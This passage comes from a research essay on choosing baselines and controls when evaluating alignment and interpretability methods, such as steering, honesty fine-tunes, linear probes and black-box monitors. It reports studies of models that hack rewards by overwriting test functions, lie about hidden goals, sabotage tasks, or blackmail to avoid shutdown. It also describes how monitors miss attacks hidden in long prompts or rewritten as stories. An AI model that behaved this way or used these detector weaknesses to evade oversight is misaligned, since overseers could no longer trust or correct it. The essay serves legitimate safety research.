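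### A reply in defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions, written by language models, of what each feature represents. They used posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They searched for SAE features whose activity predicted a tag, discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

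They then steered Gemma-2-9B by fixing a feature's activation, choosing the best of 20 values for each feature. With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score in AxBench. It still trailed prompting, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

The better labels probably explain more of the improvement than choosing a separate strength for each feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen present the separate strengths as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues write that they also chose a strength for each concept. The new study did have more answers per feature to base that choice on.

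The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original paper rather than retraining it on the Stack Exchange topics. Prompting scored higher on those topics than on the original concepts, possibly because the labels are simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The selection process also picked topics for which the SAE had a good feature, whereas a developer usually starts with a behaviour and has to use whatever features exist.

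Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because developers train models to follow instructions. Whether this matters depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that a feature represents baseball, prompting is the wrong comparator, because getting the model to talk about baseball with a prompt provides no evidence about the feature. On the judge's concept rating alone, SAE steering and prompting scored nearly the same, which is good evidence that the new labels describe what the features do.

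The objection fails when the claim is that steering is a better way to control a model, because the developer has already paid for the training that makes prompts work and can use it at almost no extra cost. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, which they say makes steering less useful in production, and they see its main value in research. An AAR is rewarded for making models safer, so its steering method should be compared with prompting.

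### Steering against prompts since AxBench

Later studies mostly agree with AxBench. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting beats activation steering overall, and few-shot examples widen the gap. Steering matches or beats prompting only for the broadest behaviours, and falls further behind as the requested behaviour gets more specific. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes prompting as competitive with common steering methods, and sometimes better, when text quality is taken into account.

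The steering method that has competed most successfully with prompting learns from prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. They trained a small model to predict the right strength for each token by imitating the effect of a prompt. Their method beat earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, so a new method can meet a required prompting baseline.

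Fine-tuning is a less common comparator in this literature. According to *From Weights to Activations*, steering studies mainly compare steering methods with one another or with prompts. Some experiments compare steering with neither prompting nor fine-tuning. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, but compares this result only with the unsteered model.

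An honesty prompt could plausibly account for some of that gain. In the original *MASK Benchmark* (2025), such a prompt added up to 12.2 points on other models. If it added 12.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B, the comparator would rise to 65.8%. The best steering method would still comfortably outperform it, but would close 45% of the remaining headroom instead of 59%.

### Honesty methods against both comparators

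Wang and colleagues tested a broader range of methods on five cases in which Claude models give false answers. Two cases used the released Claude Sonnet 3.7, and three used models trained to lie or conceal something. Without intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%.

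More elaborate methods did worse than these simple ones. They included steering towards honesty, training a separate "honest persona" into the model, and fuzzing, which adds random noise to the activations to try to disrupt whatever hides the truth. Fuzzing did work very well on one model, which Anthropic had trained to do badly at maths unless the prompt contained a password. Wang and colleagues caution that some of the failed methods might improve with dedicated development.

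These results suggest that a suite should include a prompt and a fine-tune together, as well as separately. A new honesty method that scored 60% on the five cases would beat the fine-tune alone but lose to the combination. It would be a poor choice for a developer, who can easily combine the prompt and the fine-tune.

Whether prompting or fine-tuning is stronger varies from case to case. On the model with a hidden goal, honesty fine-tuning reached 36% and prompting 10%, so prompting alone would have been a weak comparator. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuning would have been the weaker one. Using the higher of the two scores avoids having to guess in advance which method will be stronger.

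Wang and colleagues also had to rule out the possibility that a model trained to lie might stop lying after further training on any data. They fine-tuned the same models on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text, and honesty training clearly beat all of these. In Casademunt and colleagues' tests on censored models, honesty data also worked best, but ordinary chat data helped too. Prompting with examples of unrelated chat also made the models noticeably more honest, so most of the benefit of few-shot prompting may have come from filling the context with earlier conversation.

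### The same recipe without the additions

In the August AAR study, nearly all the agents' methods for sycophancy and power seeking followed one standard recipe per failure. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization about halfway through, once preference optimization scored better.

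The methods differed largely in what the agents added. Across all ten failures, 63% of methods included something to keep the model close to its original behaviour, 24% used steering, and 19% added a term that makes unwanted text less likely. When nearly every method shares a core, a score measured against the untrained model combines the value of the published recipe and the agent's additions. A plain version of that recipe is the most informative comparator for judging the agent's contribution because it separates the two.

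The additions may not always help. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of each method from 1 to 100, and complexity rose over time on all ten failures. Scores rose too, but when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. More training data didn't reliably help either. On average, a run reached about 80% of its final score in its first quarter, so a fairly early method may have given most of the benefit.

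Before training, each agent writes a short paper setting out its method's objective, data and settings. An evaluator could use this paper to build the plain version by keeping the main objective, removing the additions, tuning the usual settings and training for the same length of time. The August study did not include this step.

The study's restricted sycophancy runs give a rough idea of the result. The best unrestricted method beat the best method limited to supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation by 7.7 points of headroom, less than a third of the margin by which it beat the untrained model. The restricted method was the product of a long search, so the gap would probably be larger against a plain version.

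Rewarding agents for novelty can't replace comparison with the standard method, because a method can be new without being better. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only methods that a language model judged sufficiently new. Benchmark scores held up or improved, but in the Petri audits the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

### Simple interventions against reward hacking and in production

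The strongest simple method against reward hacking may be something other than prompting or fine-tuning on examples. In December 2025, researchers published a benchmark of interventions that act during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function testing its code. Without intervention, the model exploited the loophole on about 79% of the evaluation problems.

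The benchmark's main comparator was a model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed. Matching it is much harder than beating the model that learned to cheat, because an intervention has to achieve the comparator's near-zero cheating rate and its coding ability. Penalizing every attempt flagged by a perfect detector met this standard and even produced better code than the comparator. A perfect detector is rarely available, but penalties from a linear probe that was only about 80% accurate during training also brought cheating to zero.

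Inoculation prompting did less well. It adds an instruction during training that encourages the model to exploit the tests, then removes it so that the model is less likely to cheat without it. This gave partial protection, but some runs learned to cheat almost completely. The researchers ran each set-up only three times, and results varied widely between runs of the same one. A plain penalty would be a harder comparator than a prompt for a new method in this area, but a single run of the penalty could be misleading.

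Simple methods have also worked on commercial models, according to *Alignment is not solved* by Jan Leike of Anthropic. The company used supervised data, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for reward models to address agentic misalignment, such as a model blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. Leike writes that the rate of such behavior fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. This is a developer's account of its own product and has no controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much each method contributed. Leike also expects that many current approaches won't work in the same way once people can no longer understand what models do.

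If plain training really eliminates a failure, the task leaves no room for improvement and an agent can't earn credit on it. That would be reasonable, because the agent's effort would do more good on a failure that plain training doesn't fix.

### When a comparator is inadmissible

A comparator belongs in the suite only if a developer could use it in the situation that the claim describes. For prompting, this depends largely on who controls the prompt. In a typical jailbreak, the attacker writes the user's message but the developer still writes the system prompt. A system prompt that warns the model about disguised requests is therefore a valid comparator for a new defence, and the evaluator should test it under the same attacks even though it may well lose.

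If the developer releases the model's weights, anyone who runs the model can delete the system prompt, so a prompt doesn't count as a safeguard against those users. Fine-tuning still counts, although further training can undo it, as Wu and colleagues also note. To test a claim that a safeguard resists tampering, the evaluator should let the attacker retrain both the new method's model and the fine-tuned baseline.

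Prompting is also the wrong comparator for a claim that a method has removed knowledge from a model. An instruction not to discuss a subject leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a different prompt may recover it.

A rule that submissions must consist of trained weights, like the one in the August study, is a weaker reason to leave prompting out, because a developer can train a prompt's effect into the weights. This technique is called context distillation, and it would let developers submit a prompting baseline in the required format. The best human idea on deception used it with an honesty instruction.

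Fine-tuning isn't a valid baseline when the user can't alter the weights, as with a model available only through a company's interface. It can also be impractical. Casademunt and colleagues left out fine-tuning and steering when they moved to three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, because of the models' size. Few-shot prompting and sampling without a chat template still worked well on those models, but the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning would have worked better.

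Some fine-tunes depend on answers that nobody would have in practice. Wang and colleagues barred every method from using labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers in the test cases. Honesty matters most where people can't check the truth themselves, for example when a model has information about its own goals that its developers lack. A fine-tune on the correct answers might beat every other method in an experiment, but it would be useless where nobody has those answers. The permitted version trains on honest answers to unrelated questions, as the fine-tune that reached 52% did.

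## Linear probes and black-box monitors as required comparators

A method that detects something about a model, such as whether it is lying, sabotaging a task or hiding a goal, has two simple comparators, a linear probe on the model's activations and a black-box monitor that uses only its text. These make different mistakes, so a new detector can comfortably beat one and still lose to the other.

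### Building a linear probe

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and runs them through the model. At one layer, often near the middle, the researcher saves the activation vector for each token (a word or part of a word). For a text with n tokens and activation vectors x₁ to xₙ, the plainest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) computes

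score = w · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n + b

where w holds the learned weights and b is a learned constant.

Logistic regression chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The difference-of-means method is simpler and sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. A probe can average over tokens, use only the last token or the highest-scoring one, or learn how much weight to give each token, which makes it an attention probe.

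Finally, the researcher chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a detection. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set it so that each probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers. This step is easy to get wrong. When they re-ran a well-known deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they found a discrepancy in the published code that set its threshold. The probe had appeared to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false positives, but the corrected figure was 73.2%. Judged against the uncorrected figure, a new detector that caught 85% would wrongly appear worse than this probe.

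Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the activations as it answers. If each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, a probe for one layer has 4,097 parameters. A probe mainly requires labelled examples and access to the activations. Outside researchers lack that access when a company offers its model only through an interface.

### Building a black-box monitor

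A black-box monitor needs a prompt that describes what to look for, a transcript, and a way of turning the reply into a score. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro each transcript and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 10, that the model had lied. They counted a score of 8 or more as a lie. A researcher with labelled examples can also replace a monitor's output layer with a classifier and fine-tune the monitor on those examples.

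Refusals can make a monitor look worse than it is. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that models often refused to judge sensitive conversations. They avoided this by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to two prewritten verdicts. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), monitors running on commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the best open-weight monitors because providers blocked some requests.

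A monitor is far more expensive to run than a probe. According to Kramár and colleagues, a monitor about as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of serving that model. A monitor's accuracy depends on which text it receives. One that reads the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, can spot a plan before the model acts on it, while an action-only monitor receives just the model's actions and their results.

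### High-stakes conversations

In June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues compared how well the two methods recognize "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as conversations about medical treatment or investments. They trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using synthetic conversations from GPT-4o. The six test datasets varied widely and included medical records and attempts to elicit harmful answers.

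A common measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best probes averaged above 0.91, about the same as prompted and fine-tuned monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the compute. Prompted monitors that used the larger Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B did better.

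AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a developer has to pick one. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best monitor caught 55%. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, then out of 100,000 conversations the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and the monitor 55, and each would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

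The ranking also depends on how much effort goes into each method. Probes improved with as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting, and with more they overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B monitor. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned monitors the same examples, so the result doesn't show that probes make better use of them. Tillman and Mossing found that, even without such examples, some probes beat prompting on GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their extensively optimized prompts and partly to their harder test data.

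Probes can also respond to individual words. The best one flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency exit", and stopped flagging it once the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also miss a request for advice on "responsible money laundering". A monitor might well classify both correctly, and the two methods seem to make different errors. Averaging a probe's score with a weaker monitor's score performed better than either alone.

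### Attacks hidden in long prompts

Google DeepMind has used probes in its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed that system, trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including known jailbreaks and prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code.

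The table shows some of their results. The weighted error combines false alarms and missed attacks, and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The "windowed attention probe" computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Detector | Weighted error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
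|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 2.53% | 4.76% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Windowed attention probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Ordinary attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% |
| Averaging linear probe | 6.18% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |

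The averaging linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt. A 90-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only a ten-thousandth of the average, so the harmless code outweighs it. A linear probe that took the highest value of a running average missed only 1.73% of these attacks, but it raised false alarms on 13.55% of ordinary long prompts. An averaging probe is therefore too weak to be the only probe in a suite for long inputs, because an agent could beat it just by combining tokens more sensibly.

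One of the probes in the table came from automated research. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs, started from an ordinary attention probe and searched for better designs. The resulting probe's error was 59% lower than the averaging linear probe's and 28% lower than that of the attention probe it started from, but 24% higher than that of prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent rewarded for improving accuracy over a baseline would earn a large reward if the baseline were the linear probe and nothing if it were Gemini.

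These differences are uncertain because the error bars for the best detectors overlap. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed every language model, but their results table gives it an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04%. The stronger case for the probes is their cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower. A claim to match a monitor's accuracy at lower cost is different from a claim to be more accurate, and an evaluator should score the first kind of claim at a fixed cost.

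The most cost-effective detector was a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. A developer who already has a probe and a monitor can easily build a cascade, so a suite should include one, just as it should include an honesty prompt combined with an honesty fine-tune.

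### Sabotage and lies

Probes performed best in *Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study from FAR.AI. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 150,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. They then tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, an instruction to carry out a hidden second task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two.

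On SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated sabotage scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best action-only monitor. On BashArena, where agents do system administration, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes' leads close 43% and 17% of the gap between the monitors' scores and a perfect 1.0. They matter more at a strict threshold. With 1% false positives, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, so all the catch rates could be lower in deployment.

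The monitors in this comparison received neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld both because future models may not reason in readable text. This restriction could favour the probes, since an agent's activations may reflect an instruction that the monitor never receives. The scoring limits this advantage by counting the agent's harmless steps before the sabotage as negatives, so a probe that detected only the instruction would raise many false alarms. For a model whose reasoning is readable today, the required comparator should be a monitor that receives that reasoning.

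The winning probes were also nonlinear. On Kimi K3, two larger designs that combine information across layers and tokens reached 0.98, while a set of averaged linear probes reached 0.89. On the other large models, all the designs were within 0.05 of each other. The linear probe was therefore a useful comparator, because it showed where the extra complexity improved results.

A few months earlier, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had found much weaker results for probes. They trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it, for example by assuming that the user is a woman while claiming not to know the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. When models lied because a prompt told them to, two kinds of probe scored 0.85 and 0.81. On the specially trained models, the probes scored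 only 0.52 and 0.65, while a monitor that read the chain of thought scored 0.82. The monitor had an advantage because the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning clearly revealed the secret. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained on simple instructed lies also did poorly across more varied kinds of deception.

Part of the probes' failure came from their thresholds, which were set on ordinary chat answers and didn't suit the new setting. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they often scored lies higher than honest answers. Resetting the thresholds with a few examples from the new setting would probably have made the probes harder to beat.

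Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their own probes on seven of these model types and one they added. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. The two studies chose their test answers differently, so the difference between their results doesn't reliably measure progress.

An even simpler detector did equally well on these eight models. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, while the most complex probe, with 7.6 million parameters, had 0.908. Self-report needs no labels, training or activations, only the model's probabilities for its next word. It did worse than the best probes at catching sabotage, but evaluators should require a new detector of hidden goals to beat it.

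### Testing a tool in the hands of an agent

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe earlier comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed. In some, probes did at least as well as text monitors at predicting from a model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe, and at catching models that lie in response to unsafe requests. Their main counterexample is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), where access to a model's internals helped an investigating agent only a little.

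AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

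An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model by chatting with it, then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another model judges one of the guesses right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of 13 tool configurations 16 times per model. One configuration offered only ordinary chat, and each of the others added a single tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were text completion without the chat template (58.0%), having the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and fixing the first words of its reply (51.6%), none of which needed access to the model's internals. These rates came from versions in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs for the agent. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat. If a new tool comes with a helper model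 and its comparator doesn't, the helper may account for the whole gain.

Tools that use the model's internals helped only on some targets. On models trained on descriptive documents and given the weaker training against confessions, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confessions, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse. Honesty steering made it worse across the benchmark as a whole, cutting the success rate to 22.3%.

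A tool can look strong against one comparator and weak against another. In one experiment with 16 runs per condition, the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded once with chat alone, eight times with an SAE, and 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by asking a judge model whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. Sometimes the agent hardly used them. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled it, as when steering a model towards honesty produced false admissions of faults. The agent also failed to recognise what good evidence meant. For a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the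 expected test results, the SAE's output pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code.

An evaluator has to test a comparator used in the same way as the new method. If an AAR proposes a tool for auditing agents, the evaluator should give the same agent either the new tool or the best black-box tool, with the same target models and the same limit on its work. A score for the new tool's output alone can't be compared with an agent's success rate. The evaluator should also vary the target models, because a tool could look useful or useless depending on which models the evaluator picks. On the hardest quarter of AuditBench, for example, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

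### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The best-known case of a linear probe baseline beating the method under test came in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They hoped that a probe restricted to a few interpretable SAE features would not learn accidental patterns in the training data and so would generalize better to unfamiliar inputs. They trained the probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

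An ordinary linear probe on the full activations had an AUROC of about 0.999 even on the new data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

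The SAEs did contribute to the linear probe's success. In an early version of the training data, some harmless requests were questions, but every harmful request was an instruction. The researchers noticed this because one of the SAE features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. They removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to rely on punctuation.

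Other methods can find such flaws too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results from simple methods that don't use SAEs. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their account is more credible because they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines.

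Researchers disagree about what the linear probe's win shows. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of *AuditBench*, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. He thought the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind study, replied that if the case for SAEs rests on their practical value, they should work on important tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

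A linear probe also uses the model's internals, but Marks would count it as an ordinary baseline, not as evidence for interpretability, when researchers use it only as a classifier and never interpret the direction it finds. This distinction matters little for assigning credit, because the SAE method has to beat the linear probe if a developer could use the probe on the same model with the same data.

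A commenter on the study raised a better objection: the test favoured linear probes. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, while a probe trained on clean labels is close to the ideal tool for finding a known concept. The appeal of SAEs is that they might reveal concepts nobody has labelled. A linear probe can't search for an unknown problem, so it isn't a valid comparator for a claim of discovery. The appropriate comparators for such a claim are other ways of exploring a model, such as the black-box tools in AuditBench. Marks reports that semantic search over the training data was a good baseline for SAEs in an earlier auditing exercise.

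### Why a detector has to beat both

A claim about detection should be tested against both a probe and a monitor whenever the developer could use both. The probe was harder to beat for sabotage in *Telling FIBS*, while the monitor was harder to beat for high-stakes conversations and for cyberattacks on Gemini. Nobody could have reliably predicted from the type of task which would be harder to beat. Both cost little compared with a research run, even if a monitor would be too expensive to use on every conversation in deployment.

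The monitor is especially important for methods that claim to reveal what a model is thinking. Denamganaï (2026) argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that access to a model's internals can help only with questions that the transcript doesn't settle. The paper examines a system in which one network describes an activation vector in English and another rebuilds the vector from the description. The second network picked the description of the right activation over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent description with a single false claim, it picked the true one only 60.2% of the time, which is within the range of chance for 35 examples.

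All the false claims in this test contradicted the conversation, so a black-box monitor with the transcript would probably have rejected most of them. Without that comparator, readers might take the 320 correct matches as evidence that the descriptions are reliable enough for oversight.

Denamganaï's argument also suggests that probes should have an advantage when the text doesn't show which model is lying. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, two models deny having the same hidden goal in conversations with the same structure, but only one is lying. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, while a monitor that receives only the denials should do no better than chance. The monitor is still worth running in such a test, because a score well above chance would mean that the text contains cues to which model is lying, and the new detector may be relying on them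 too.

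## Random controls and trivial predictors

A monitor that can only guess which of two models is lying is a control rather than a baseline. A baseline shows whether a new method adds anything to what a developer already has, while a control shows whether the metric can distinguish the claimed mechanism from its absence. For example, nobody would deploy a probe trained on shuffled labels, but if it scores as well as the real probe, the score is no evidence that the real probe detected anything.

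If a baseline scores well, the agent needs a better method, but if a control scores well, the evaluator may need a better test, because the agent's method could be sound even though the metric can't show it.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) applied this idea to SAEs. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. Both start with random weights, which training then adjusts.

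The researchers built three controls by keeping part of the SAE random. The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random directions and trains only the encoder. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder weights, so chance largely determines which texts activate each feature, and it learns only the activation thresholds and the directions. In the soft-frozen SAE, the directions can move a little. After each training step, the researchers pull back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

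They trained ordinary SAEs and these controls on the same activations, then compared them on four common metrics:

- Explained variance measures how closely the SAE rebuilds the activations.
- For interpretability, a language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and a second model uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it.
- Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept from other texts, and measures how accurately that feature classifies them.
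- Causal editing transfers feature values from one word to another, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same.

The best control for each metric scored close to the fully trained SAE: 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. No single control achieved all three scores. The table gives the results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

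| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.50 on sparse probing, so the trained SAE closes 44% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, but only about 9% of the gap between the frozen decoder and a perfect score. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's size inflates the scores. Each SAE here has 73,728 features, and some of them will match almost any concept by chance.

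The trained SAEs still did significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across two models and three layers. The remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs and controls perform equally, because each used only three training runs per SAE.

The soft-frozen SAE is also a weak control, because it still learns. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r has the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where u can be any direction at right angles to r. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so almost any concept is nearly at right angles to r. Training could therefore give a feature a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a concept, compared with about 0.02 typically expected by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has almost no chance of closely matching a given concept, but a partial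 match may be enough to do well on these metrics.

Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum possible similarity to about 0.3. The tighter limit lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so most of the soft-frozen SAE's performance doesn't depend on the extra freedom the looser limit allows.

An experiment with artificial data gives a more direct reason to distrust explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs. An AAR rewarded for interpretability scores could earn nearly full credit with an SAE whose directions had barely moved from their random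 starting points.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) uses random vectors as a control for a steering vector meant to make Gemma-2-9B explain things through analogies. The steering vector raised a combined quality score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it unchanged.

One random vector isn't always enough for a reliable control. *GEMS* (2026) steered a model toward ethical viewpoints and counted how often this made related words more probable. The real vectors did so in about 77% of cases. The random vectors averaged about 48%, but individual results ranged from 10% to 76%. With 50 cases per result, sampling error alone would rarely move a true rate of 50% outside 36% to 64%, so some random vectors had substantial effects. An agent that could choose its own random vector could pick a low-scoring one and make almost any method look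 good by comparison.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing the real result with many random ones. If k of B random controls score at least as well as the real method, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the method does no better than the controls. With three random vectors, p can't go below 0.25. An evaluator needs at least 19 to reach 0.05.

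A control can also fail because the rest of the method is too flexible. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steered a model successfully at a fixed strength. They did much better when the strength varied with the context, although learned directions were still better on average. Much of such a method's success may therefore come from the learned strengths. An agent that claims to have found a meaningful direction should get credit only for its margin over random directions with the same flexible strengths.

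The corresponding control for probes uses random labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could classify "walk" as a verb because the activations represent grammar or because the probe has memorised the word. To help distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang trained a second probe on a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), giving each word the same random label everywhere it appears. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but the ELMo probes had much higher selectivity.

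Selectivity has known problems, though a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents it as a check on probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table solves the control task almost perfectly by giving each known word its label and each new word the most frequent label. If 5% of the test words are new and the most frequent label covers 20% of cases, the table is right 96% of the time. Activations that identify words clearly can thus make a probe look unselective. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers switched to a model with random weights, which confirmed that it depends on the model as well as the probe.

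### Random rewards

In reinforcement learning, a random control can come close to the real method. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 29.1 points from 49.4%. Assigning rewards by coin flip raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding selected wrong answers by 24.1.

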